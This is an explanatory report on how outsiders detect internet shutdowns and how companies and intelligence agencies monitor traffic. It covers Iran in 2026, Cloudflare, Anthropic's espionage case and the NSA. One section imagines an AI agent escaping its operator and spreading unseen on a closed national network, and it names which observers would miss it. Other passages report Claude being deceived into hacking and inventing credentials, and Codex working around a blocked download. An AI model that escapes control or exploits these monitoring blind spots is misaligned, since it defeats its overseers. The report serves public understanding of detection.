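On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's internet providers withdrew about 3,500 BGP routes within minutes, and most of the country's networks disappeared from the routing table until 2 February. Alberto Dainotti and colleagues later compared archived BGP data with the traffic reaching CAIDA's telescope. They found that traffic from Egypt, much of it from computers infected with Conficker, had also collapsed. In Libya, which disconnected a few weeks later, they found signs that someone had also tested a less visible method of blocking packets while leaving the routes up.

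In 2026 Iran used that method to cut off about 90 million people for almost three months. Observers abroad still noticed within hours because they relied on more than routing data.

### Three signals and an alarm

IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), a project at Georgia Tech, looks for outages in three kinds of data, as its *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) explains. Every five minutes, it checks the BGP archives for routes to each country's addresses. It also pings about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses, each at least once every ten minutes, by sending a short message that most devices return automatically. Finally, it counts how many addresses in each country send stray traffic to Merit's telescope each minute, a number that falls during a disconnection.

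An automatic alert system compares the latest value with recent history. Suppose it raises an alert when the number of responding blocks drops below 80% of its median over the past seven days. If 10,000 blocks normally respond, a drop to 7,900 triggers the alert. A brief dip earlier in the week hardly changes the median. But once a shutdown has lasted more than three and a half days, most of the values in the window come from the shutdown, so the median falls to the new level and the alert ends even though the country is still offline. Analysts therefore have to compare a long shutdown with the weeks before it. The threshold also has to suit the signal. Routes barely change from day to day, so a loss of a few per cent can matter, but the threshold for telescope traffic has to allow for the normal rise and fall with people's waking hours.

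Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service, measures how much people use the internet by counting requests to websites on Cloudflare's network and lookups through its 1.1.1.1 resolver. Cloudflare then looks for large deviations from the expected pattern. NetBlocks, an independent monitoring organisation, combines pings, traffic data, routing data and tests run by users, and posts the results on social media, often as a percentage of normal connectivity. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) compared these services and found that they broadly agreed on timing. The paper also noted that NetBlocks had published no evidence for one of its main claims, that Iran's partial restoration in January let people reach only approved services. Separate tests by volunteers supported that claim. NetBlocks is useful for learning quickly of a disruption, but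 Radar gives outsiders more data to examine.

The services' percentages aren't interchangeable. When Iran disconnected for the second time in 2026, NetBlocks put connectivity at about 4% of normal and then 1%, IODA put ping responses at about 3%, and Cloudflare put traffic at well under 1%. IODA counts responding networks, so its figure can stay above zero if a few servers remain online in many places, even when almost nobody is using the internet.

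### Telling a shutdown from a power cut

On 27 June 2026 a power cut in Tanzania caused a sharp fall in internet traffic. In *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026), Cloudflare's data for that day looks nearly identical to its data from October 2025, when Tanzania's government shut down the internet during an election. An observer couldn't have distinguished the power cut from the shutdown using traffic data alone.

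The timing of an outage often helps to identify its cause. Sudan had ten outages in April 2026, each lasting about three and a half hours and coinciding with a national exam, because the government wanted to prevent cheating. In Venezuela, traffic dropped at the moment an earthquake struck. The pattern across providers is another clue, because a broken cable mainly affects the companies that depend on it. When a fibre was cut near Saint Lucia in June, one provider's traffic fell to almost nothing and the country's fell by about 60%. The effects of physical attacks can also be local. After drone strikes on Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, traffic to that cloud region stayed low for months.

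A government order can hit every provider at once. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) reports that the number of machines Censys could find in January fell by 98.7% on the state telecom's networks, 95.5% on commercial providers' and 94.4% on mobile networks. A nationwide power failure could cause a similar drop, so observers still need reports from residents or the electricity company to tell the two apart. War makes the cause harder to identify, because missiles can damage cables and power stations while a government is ordering a shutdown.

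### Iran learns to keep its routes up

Iran can disconnect quickly because nearly all its international traffic passes through one state company, the Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC). A second gateway mainly serves universities.

In November 2019 the government imposed a near-total shutdown during protests over fuel prices. IODA dates it from the evening of the 16th to the morning of the 21st, while Georgia Tech (2026) gives almost seven days and other accounts almost two weeks, probably because they differ on how much recovery counts as the end. IODA describes route withdrawals as the main method, but Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's analysis of the archives shows that about 85% of Iran's IPv4 blocks still had a route on 17 November, after the shutdown had begun, and that the share reached its low of 55% only on the 21st. So TIC was evidently also discarding traffic for blocks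 that still had routes.

During the protests of September 2022, Iran's government cut mobile service at night for about two weeks but left fixed lines on, which limited the economic damage. In June 2025, during a war with Israel, it reduced international traffic by roughly 90% with hardly any change in the routes. The government said it did this to deter Israeli cyberattacks. Reports of the shutdown's length range from 48½ hours for the most complete phase to about two weeks for the whole disruption. Cui's *When Networks Stay Up, But Services Disappear* describes tests of individual services, which showed that the shutdown spread in phases and that services recovered unevenly.

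The next shutdown had some warning signs. Residents reported local disruptions from 29 December 2025, as protests over living costs spread. *What we know about Iran's Internet shutdown* (Belson, 2026) reports that on IranCell, a large mobile network, the share of web requests using HTTP/3, a newer protocol, fell from as much as 40% to 5% on 31 December. Aceto and colleagues found that requests from people also dropped in early January, while bots made up a growing share. They suggest that unreliable connections drove people away while bots kept sending requests. These signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, because a public holiday fell on 2 January and peak traffic had recovered by the 5th.

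On 8 January, at 11:42 UTC, TIC began withdrawing its IPv6 routes. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reports that this had little immediate effect because IPv6 carried under 1% of the traffic entering Iran. At 16:30 UTC, 8 p.m. in Tehran, IPv4 traffic began to collapse, and by 18:45 it had almost stopped, even though about 98% of Iran's IPv4 address space was still in the routing table. Doug Madory, an analyst at the network-monitoring company Kentik, published a first report little more than an hour after the last connections failed. IODA posted about the disruption the same day.

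The government also disrupted phone calls and the domestic network that was meant to keep working during a shutdown. Even the special SIM cards of favoured users stopped working. Project Ainita, a group that follows Iran's internet, took this as a sign of haste. Small amounts of traffic returned and vanished before a fuller recovery on 27 January, which still left traffic at about a quarter of its earlier level.

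The second shutdown began at about 07:00 UTC on 28 February, the day the United States and Israel launched airstrikes. On 26 May, 87 days later, Iran's vice president announced that access was returning, and Cloudflare (2026) recorded a marked rise in traffic from 11:00 UTC. By evening traffic had reached 40% of its highest level of the year, with 91.6% of web requests coming from Tehran. New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making* calls it the longest shutdown recorded in any country. Madory disagrees because Libya's lasted nearly six months in 2011, although it affected far fewer people.

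### What the government said

The government cited national security for both shutdowns in 2026. But *Iran's Internet Blackout* (Madory, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said in early March that access was going to people who could "carry the voice of the government further". Officials and state media workers used unfiltered "white" SIM cards, and in April the government introduced "Internet Pro", which sold access to approved businesses and individuals. National security doesn't easily explain why military officials and diplomats, who are obvious targets for foreign hackers, stayed connected, though disconnecting most of the population might have protected some computers.

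Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета* reports that First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref criticised filtering in September. He argued that the state had less control over security because so many Iranians were using tools to get around the blocks.

### How one signal misleads

A router can announce a route and still discard every packet that arrives for it. If Iran had withdrawn its IPv4 routes, as Egypt did, nobody could have reached the outside world normally. With the routes in place, TIC could let chosen users through and block the rest.

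Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka compared routing data, Censys scans and their own probes, and found several ways to misread the shutdowns:

| Evidence from 2026 | What it showed | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| IPv4 routes | 80–88% of Iran's blocks kept a route throughout | Iran stayed online |
| Censys scans, April to May | Visible machines rose from 11,000 to 73,000 | Access was gradually returning |
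| Censys scans after each shutdown | About 3.3 million machines, up from 935,000 before January | Iran had become 3.6 times as connected |
| Machines located in Iran that kept answering | More than 1,000 belonged to ArvanCloud, a web-hosting network | The government had exempted all of them |

Most of the additional machines didn't exist. About 89% of those visible after the shutdowns answered on port 5353, which devices normally use to find printers and other services nearby, and their answers were empty. The researchers sent the same query to every address in 20 blocks. At four of their five vantage points, about 93% of the addresses replied, including addresses that no individual device can use, and every reply was the same 46 bytes. When they asked for a random name instead, they got no such replies. They concluded that a device at Iran's international gateway was forging the answers.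 It's unclear why, but anyone who only counted replies would have included millions of computers that didn't exist.

ArvanCloud's machines were real, but about 98% of the routes to them went through its sites abroad, so TIC's filters never handled that traffic. A database that assigns addresses to countries doesn't record routes, so the researchers had to check which networks each route passed through.

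Their own probes showed the end of the shutdown more clearly. Twice a day, the probes tried to connect to one fixed address in each of 4,417 Iranian blocks. For weeks, about 2% of these addresses were reachable. On 26 May the share jumped to about 10.5% within about 18 hours, at all five vantage points, while the share of blocks with routes rose by only 0.2 percentage points. Many of the chosen addresses had no machine that would answer, so the 10.5% isn't an estimate of how many Iranians were back online, but the sudden, simultaneous change points to a central decision.

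The scans were less reliable for dating the start of the shutdown. Censys keeps machines in its list for up to 72 hours after they stop answering, so its raw count didn't fall sharply until 2 March. After correcting for this, the researchers dated the start to 1 March and interpreted a smaller change on 28 February as a partial shutdown. Cloudflare, Kentik and IODA all recorded a near-total collapse on the morning of the 28th, so the one-day delay is probably due to how the scans work.

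### Networks built to keep outsiders out

These measurements all cover Iran's connection to the rest of the world. Its domestic system, the National Information Network, lets Iranians use approved services when the international links are down. Madory helped map it in 2012 using servers inside the country, and found that it used private addresses beginning with 10. Machines elsewhere on the internet can't connect to such addresses, which home routers also use. An outside scanner therefore can't list the machines on this part of the network, and a network telescope abroad can't record probes between them.

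Traffic samples have a similar gap, because a company like Cloudflare doesn't see an Iranian's visit to a domestic website hosted on a domestic server. Iranian providers also put many customers behind shared addresses, which makes throttling in one city hard to detect from abroad.

Volunteers could fill some of these gaps. OONI, a non-profit, publishes an app that tests whether websites and messaging services work from the user's phone. The app can't send its results during a complete shutdown. Running it at other times is dangerous for the user, and IODA warns that the Iranian authorities would regard measurement from inside the country as seditious. Rights groups such as Filterwatch collect reports from residents. These can describe a blocked neighbourhood that national statistics miss, but outsiders can rarely check them.

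China's Great Firewall filters traffic on the country's international links. It forges DNS answers and sends false messages that cut connections to banned sites. Aceto and colleagues note that Iran's filters, like China's, act on traffic in both directions. This helps researchers, who can send a query into the country and learn from the forged answer which names are banned, without involving anyone inside. But it also makes other probes ambiguous, because the firewall may have caused a failed connection, not the machine being tested. The firewall also blocks many foreign services, so the companies that run them get a small and unrepresentative sample of Chinese traffic. Volunteers who test banned sites risk drawing attention to themselves.

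Russia has put its controls closer to customers. Its "sovereign internet" law, in force since November 2019, requires providers to install filtering boxes that the regulator, Roskomnadzor, controls remotely. It also lets Roskomnadzor take over traffic routing in an emergency. Because the boxes sit inside providers' networks, they can interfere with connections that never leave Russia, and a probe that gets through one provider is weak evidence about the next. In 2022 many Russian government websites began refusing visitors from abroad, so outside probes could record a failure while Russians were using the sites normally. In June 2025 Russian providers began letting through only the first 16 kilobytes of pages delivered through Cloudflare, so Cloudflare's traffic figures for Russia now partly measure this blocking. Russia has also blocked OONI's public database, so volunteers there can't easily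 look up what others have found.

Other governments can buy such systems. In September 2025 someone leaked more than 100,000 internal documents from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with links to Fang Binxing, one of the Great Firewall's main designers. Amnesty International, the research group InterSecLab and several news organisations examined the files and identified customers in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Geedge's equipment sits in internet providers' networks, where it can inspect traffic, detect and block VPNs, and connect online activity to individual subscribers.

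For outsiders the effects are much the same as in Iran. The equipment can discard probes without changing the routes, and it can remove users from foreign companies' traffic samples. It may be more dangerous for volunteers, because a phone that tests dozens of banned websites in a row stands out, and the operator can look up its owner. The equipment also gives the state a detailed record of what machines in the country are doing. Outsiders learned how it worked from leaked documents, after years of their own measurements had revealed only parts of it.

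### What an AI incident inside would show abroad

Outsiders can therefore tell within hours that a country has gone offline, but they can see little of what is happening on the machines inside it. Suppose an AI agent in a data centre on a closed national network escapes its operator's control and copies itself to other servers. If it spreads only between private addresses, no network telescope, honeypot or scanner abroad will record it. The data centre, the internet providers and whoever runs the filtering equipment might have excellent records, but a government could order them all to keep them secret.

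The agent would become visible abroad if it sent traffic across the border. If it probed random public addresses, some of the probes could hit a foreign telescope. Stray traffic can get out even during a shutdown. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) reports a small increase in April 2026 from IranCell, which was taking part in Internet Pro. If the agent broke into a foreign company, rented a server abroad or used a foreign AI model, the companies involved would have logs of it. Payments might be visible too. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026) reports that Bitcoin activity attributed to Iran kept rising while most people were offline, though the transactions couldn't show who could reach their accounts.

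As with other intrusions, a foreign company's logs might contain only a shared or hijacked address, with no evidence that the same program was spreading through a data centre elsewhere.

A shutdown wouldn't necessarily cut off the agent's traffic either. Iran kept selected institutions connected in 2026, and it would probably do the same for a state laboratory or an important data centre. With most of the country's other traffic gone, outsiders might even notice a sudden burst from one of these networks more easily.

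The government's response could be another clue, but an ambiguous one. If officials cut the country's links to contain an agent, IODA and Cloudflare would detect the drop but could not distinguish it from a shutdown over protests or war. If officials disconnected only the affected data centre, a few blocks of addresses would stop responding, which happens somewhere in the world every day.

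## Cloudflare, Microsoft and Anthropic: what a few companies can see

A few private companies hold most of the detailed records, even where no government hides a network from outsiders. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, reports that more than 20% of the web sits behind the company's network and that 36% of the world's most-visited sites use it. The three took some of their data from a presentation to Cloudflare's investors. At its busiest in 2025, Cloudflare handled more than 129 million web requests a second.

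Cloud hosting is even more concentrated. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. A hosting company can record payment details and which addresses a server contacts, but not necessarily what the server's software is doing.

Microsoft also receives endpoint telemetry (records from the computers themselves, such as which programs ran and what started them). In 2025 it said it processed more than 100 trillion security signals a day, but that number is hard to interpret because a signal could be anything from a login to a scanned email. A better indication of its reach came in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. By the next day, Microsoft could estimate that the update had hit 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all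 Windows machines.

### What a decrypting network sees

When someone opens a site behind Cloudflare, the encrypted connection ends at one of Cloudflare's servers. The server decrypts the request, checks it for signs of an attack, and either answers from a stored copy or passes the request to the site over a second connection. Cloudflare can therefore read which page the visitor wants and what they type into a form. An internet carrier can't read either of these, and a network telescope wouldn't receive the request.

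Cloudflare can also compare activity across sites. If an agent opens accounts on ten unrelated websites, each owner sees only one new account, which looks normal. If each site has a 20% chance of being behind Cloudflare, the chance that at least one of them is behind it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This is the same formula used for telescopes, with a fifth of the web in place of a thousandth of the address space. But Cloudflare still has to recognise the agent's requests among the millions of others that arrive every second.

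### Sorting people, crawlers and agents

*Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026) describes how Cloudflare sorts the bots it knows into eleven categories. Site owners can set simple rules for three of them. "Search" bots index pages to answer questions later, "training" bots collect text for building AI models, and "agent" bots do a job for a person, usually while that person waits. A bot can belong to several categories. Google's main crawler, for example, collects pages for both search and AI training. Weiss and colleagues report that training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025.

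These categories depend heavily on what a bot's operator discloses. Bots traditionally identify themselves with a line of text in each request, which anyone can copy. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, describes a website whose largest "AI crawler" was a program searching for login details under a nonprofit's name.

Other bots don't identify themselves. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents operating an ordinary browser often get past detection systems by behaving like people. It also cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly obstructed 7 to 15% of real traffic. At a group of publishers, Akamai found eight times as much traffic from disguised scraping programs as from declared AI bots. Akamai sells the tools that made this comparison, and some of the scraping may have had nothing to do with AI, but a count of declared bots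 clearly misses a lot of automated traffic.

The totals are therefore uncertain, and people have misreported them. In June 2026 Cloudflare's data showed bots of all kinds making about 57% of web page requests. The figure leaves out video, apps and email, as VPNCentral's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* points out. SiliconANGLE's *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans* (2026) wrongly attributed all of the bot requests to AI agents, and Weiss and colleagues also called the figure a milestone for "agent traffic". AI bots made only 4.2% of page requests on average in 2025, although Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* counts Google's crawler separately. Thales, a French security company, thinks bots overtook people back in 2023. No company sees the whole web, so nobody can settle when it happened.

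Agent traffic is growing. The security company HUMAN reports that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms rose about 80-fold (7,851%) in a year. It probably started from a low level, since training crawlers still make up 67.5% of the AI traffic HUMAN records.

### Signing a request

A method called Web Bot Auth is meant to prevent bots from impersonating one another. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture*, who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe these steps:

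1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. Before requesting a page, the agent writes a short text containing the name of the site it wants to visit, the time, an expiry time and the public key's fingerprint. It should also add a random number that it hasn't used before.
3. The agent signs this text with the private key. It sends the signature with the request, usually along with the address where the public key can be found.
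4. The site, or Cloudflare on its behalf, fetches the public key and checks the signature.
5. If the signature is valid and hasn't expired, the site knows which operator's key signed the request and can decide whether to answer.

The signed text names the site being visited, so a dishonest site can't reuse the signature to visit another one. If the site keeps track of the random numbers, nobody can resend a copied request either. The impostor that Manic describes could still use the nonprofit's name but couldn't produce its signature.

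Cloudflare introduced a "signed agent" category in 2025. Lee's *The age of agents* lists the first four members: OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, and the browsing services Browserbase and Anchor Browser. An IETF working group has since taken over the proposal, but its *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) is still a draft.

Signing is voluntary, and Meunier and Major say the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent that doesn't want to identify itself. People's browsers don't sign their requests, so a site can't reject every unsigned one. It still has to work out which unsigned visitors are bots.

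A valid signature doesn't prove good intentions either. It identifies the company that operates the agent, and the draft forbids tying a key to a particular person. If a customer told a signed agent to try stolen passwords, the site would learn the company's name but not the customer's. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) describes a partial remedy, a scrambled user ID that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) also says that identity doesn't guarantee good behaviour, and describes continuous checks on bots Cloudflare has already approved.

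A runaway agent would be easy to trace while it used its maker's browsing service, because it would sign its requests. If it copied itself to another server, it could no longer sign them unless it also took the signing key.

### Agents on people's computers

Endpoint telemetry can identify an agent without a signature, because it records which program started which. For example, it might record that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, opened a command window and ran a script in it.

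Recognising an attack is harder, because legitimate software can behave like an intruder. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of records from customers' Windows computers in June 2026, when programming agents were setting off rules that the security company had written to catch intruders. Rules against stealing passwords accounted for 56% of the blocks, measured by the number of computers affected. In one case, OpenAI's Codex was trying to download a legitimate installer for the programming language Python. Sophos blocked its attempts to use one built-in Windows tool for the download, so Codex switched to another, as a human intruder would.

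Sophos describes the shift as small so far. Its records also cover only computers that run its software, and an attacker's own machine presumably doesn't.

### The espionage campaign in Anthropic's records

A company that hosts an AI model can see the instructions an attacker gives it. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that someone was using Claude Code to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group but doesn't explain why. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

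The attackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity companies and were testing defences. Their software also divided the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a server or testing a password, that looked legitimate on their own. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness and write code to exploit it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the break-in. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude did some of this work badly, and claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

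The sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. At the peak of the activity, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second, which no person could have typed. Claude was also reading far more than it wrote, a sign that it was sorting through stolen data rather than explaining things to someone. Speed alone wouldn't have identified an attack, because legitimate programming agents are fast too. In earlier misuse cases, Anthropic had used classifiers, which flag harmful requests, and hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises many conversations and then summarises the summaries. Hierarchical summarisation can reveal a pattern across requests that each look harmless.

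Nobody else could see as much of the campaign as Anthropic. An internet provider would have recorded encrypted traffic to Anthropic, and each victim could have recorded only the attack on itself, which mostly used common open-source tools. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and authorities. It told the public in November, about two months after discovering the campaign. It hasn't disclosed how long the attackers were active before the discovery.

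### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. About two-thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. Anthropic can therefore observe preparations for an attack before there is any trace of it on the victim's network.

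The study gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker, how much Claude helped, and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent all the accounts Anthropic banned, let alone the attackers it missed.

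The number of techniques an attacker used was a poor guide to risk. The espionage group had a risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out a long series of steps without help, and the catalogue has no entry for that. A defender who lists the techniques found on a victim's network could easily miss this automation.

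Anthropic would have no such records if the attackers had run an open-weight (freely downloadable) model themselves. A cloud company might know that someone had rented powerful chips, and a victim could still find the intrusion in its own logs, as the AI company Hugging Face did. Attackers who use hosted models can also spread their work over several providers, and Anthropic admits it can see only what happens on Claude.

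### Who can check

Companies have good reasons not to release raw records. Cloudflare's traffic includes what people read and type on other companies' websites, and conversations with Claude can contain customers' trade secrets. Contracts may forbid sharing the records. A full account of how a company caught an attacker could also help other attackers avoid detection.

But outsiders can't reproduce the findings. When Anthropic published its espionage report, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that it contained no indicators of compromise. This was a serious omission, because other organisations needed them to search their own logs for the same attackers. Anthropic did share information with authorities, industry partners and some of the affected organisations, so a few outsiders may have been able to check parts of the report.

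The companies also choose what to disclose. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* describes a later Anthropic report, which covered misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic described the cases in the report as the most notable and novel rather than typical. They included nine influence operations, some of which Anthropic may have seen before any posts appeared on social media. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are deciding what counts as safe without democratic oversight.

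Cloudflare and Anthropic both have a commercial interest in what they report. Cloudflare sells tools that block bots or charge them for access, so alarming bot figures help its business. It also decides which bots count as honest, and Lee and Becker call the threat of losing that status "a deterrent with teeth". Anthropic's espionage report revealed an embarrassing misuse of its product, but it also advertised how capable the product was and argued that defenders needed it. These interests don't make the findings false, and without Anthropic's disclosure the public might never have learned that an AI model was involved in the espionage.

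Outsiders do get some access. Cloudflare's *AI Insights* page has charts of AI bot traffic and tools for exploring and downloading data. The company's public directory shows the traffic of each verified bot and signed agent. These are totals, so outsiders can't use them to look for an unknown agent or check whether Cloudflare labelled a visitor correctly. Anthropic gave Verizon an analysis of 11 months of its misuse data for a widely read annual report on data breaches, and put an interactive version of its own study online. In both cases, Anthropic had already chosen and classified the accounts.

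Since October 2025, European law has let researchers approved by a national regulator request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. This right doesn't cover a content network's traffic or a security company's endpoint records.

In the Mirai investigation, Google checked the researchers' list of infected addresses against its own logs without handing over the logs. Someone who had found a suspicious group of addresses could ask Cloudflare or Anthropic to do the same, which would expose less private data than sharing the logs.

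## The NSA and its partners: the largest telemetry and the hardest to share

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its foreign partners do signals intelligence, the collection of other people's communications and electronic signals. They can collect in places that no company or university can reach, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep the results secret. When Google checked the Mirai researchers' list against its logs, its answer revealed little about Google. An intelligence agency would find the same exchange harder, because even a "yes" would reveal to an adversary which traffic the agency collects.

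### Cables and search tools

Much of what the public knows about this collection comes from documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists in 2013, and from court opinions and oversight reports that the US government later released.

One method is to copy traffic from fibre-optic cables. The Snowden documents describe Tempora, a programme run by Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. By 2012 GCHQ had attached probes to more than 200 cables and could process the traffic from at least 46 of them at once. It kept the contents for three days and the metadata (who contacted whom, and when) for 30 days. NSA analysts could also search the collection. Unlike a network telescope, a cable tap records traffic between machines in normal use. Encryption now hides most of the contents but not the metadata.

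*PCLOB Releases Its (Very Redacted) XKEYSCORE Study* (Savage, 2024) describes XKEYSCORE as the program that NSA analysts use to search this data. The program covers communications that the agency collects in bulk abroad under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order that governs much American spying outside the United States. A 2008 NSA presentation listed 700 XKEYSCORE servers around the world, according to Vice. Its slides suggested that analysts could find suspects without a name or address, for example by looking for people who used encryption or wrote in a language unusual for their region, though many innocent people also fit those descriptions.

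Outsiders can't tell how well such searches work. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US government watchdog, finished a classified study of XKEYSCORE in 2020. Board member Travis LeBlanc objected that the board hadn't examined the program's effectiveness or cost. He also complained that the NSA had provided no written legal analysis that predated its use of the program, FedScoop reports.

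### Section 702

Inside the United States, the NSA collects foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, added in 2008, lets the government compel that help without a separate court order for each target. PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) describes the main steps:

1. Once a year, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask a special court to approve the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for collecting it.
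2. The NSA chooses targets. Each must be a foreigner who is believed to be abroad and likely to have that kind of intelligence.
3. The government orders companies to hand over the targets' communications.
4. Analysts search the stored messages by name, email address or phone number.

Most of the material comes from providers such as Google. Fortune (2023) calls this "downstream" collection, known as PRISM in the leaked documents. The government can also have the companies that run major cables filter passing traffic for a target's address. In a 2011 opinion, the court put the total at more than 250 million internet communications a year, about 91% of them from providers.

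PCLOB doesn't consider this bulk collection, because the government selects each target individually. But there were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, and the NSA also receives the messages that other people, including Americans, send them.

The need for a target limits what Section 702 can detect. An analyst has to start with an identifier, such as an email address a hacker uses. Snowden documents published in 2015 show that the Justice Department had allowed the NSA to search cables for addresses and patterns associated with hacking, but only if the agency could link them to a foreign government. The NSA had wanted permission to search without that link, because investigators often don't know at first who an intruder works for.

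Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after a final six-week extension that Congress passed in April (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*, 2026). Collection continues because existing court orders stay in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026), and a company that defies one can still be in contempt of court. The orders expire on 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026). After that, the government would generally need a separate order for each target and would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or its agent, which could be difficult early in a hacking investigation. Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333 would continue.

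Supporters hope to renew Section 702 through the annual defence bill before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026) reports in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects the next Congress to insist on "a very different 702". As of 18 November, negotiators hadn't decided whether to include the renewal in the bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

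### What the collection has done for cyber defence

PCLOB's staff write that the government has used Section 702 since 2023 to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The full version of their report is classified. In 2023, while seeking an earlier renewal, officials released more specific examples. They said Section 702 had helped them identify the hacker behind the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and recover most of the bitcoin the company had paid. They also said it had helped a non-profit recover from an Iranian ransomware attack in 2022 without paying. These uses are plausible, but the government picked the examples, and nobody outside it can check what Section 702 contributed.

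A more routine use is to find out whom a foreign hacker is attacking. If the NSA reads the hacker's messages, it may find a list of victims who don't yet know about the break-in. NSA reports normally hide Americans' identities, so an official has to request a victim's name before anyone can warn them. Officials often make such requests to notify hacking victims, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

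Looking for victims of cyberattacks can also mean searching for Americans' information on a large scale. The FBI reported up to 3.4 million such searches in 2021, about 1.9 million of which concerned possible victims of foreign hackers trying to break into critical infrastructure. A strict warrant rule could slow this work. Lawmakers tried to allow for this in a 2024 warrant amendment, which would have exempted searches for known technical signatures of cyberattacks but failed in the House on a 212–212 vote.

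### SolarWinds

The most damaging evidence of the limits of the government's monitoring came in 2020. Hackers had broken into SolarWinds and hidden a backdoor in updates to Orion, its network management software. The company began distributing the updates in March, exposing as many as 18,000 customers. The hackers then compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The security company FireEye revealed the operation on 13 December, about nine months later, after investigating a breach of its own. One clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account. The Washington Times (2021) reports that federal cybersecurity officials hadn't known about the operation, and that the Senate Intelligence Committee worried the government might never have found it on its own.

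The following March, the NSA's director, General Paul Nakasone, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that the failure occurred because "we can't see all of the dots". The NSA could follow foreign hackers abroad, but they had learned to rent American servers, which left "a blind spot for us". He also said that legal barriers discouraged companies from telling the government about intrusions.

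Nakasone said it was right to restrict the NSA to foreign networks and did not ask for domestic powers, though senators repeatedly gave him the chance, according to Nextgov's *Nakasone deflects senators' invitations to seek domestic spying powers* (2021). The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a ‘blind spot’ for detecting attacks* (2021) reports that he suggested other remedies, such as requiring hosting companies to verify their customers' identities.

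The blind spot explains only part of the failure. The hackers were Russian and presumably planned the operation abroad, where the NSA could legally watch them. It hasn't reported picking up any warning there. The government also had sensors on federal agencies' internet connections, but they mainly looked for known threats. In May 2020 the Justice Department noticed odd traffic from a server running Orion, but the outside investigators who examined it didn't realise that the software update was to blame, Wired reported in 2023.

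Private passive DNS databases had also been storing traces of the backdoor for months. Each copy looked up names under a single domain, and many of these names contained a coded version of the victim's network name. After FireEye published the domain, researchers decoded the names and identified many of the affected organisations. Wider government collection might have added another copy of these records, but someone would still have needed a reason to examine that domain.

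### Why the findings stay secret

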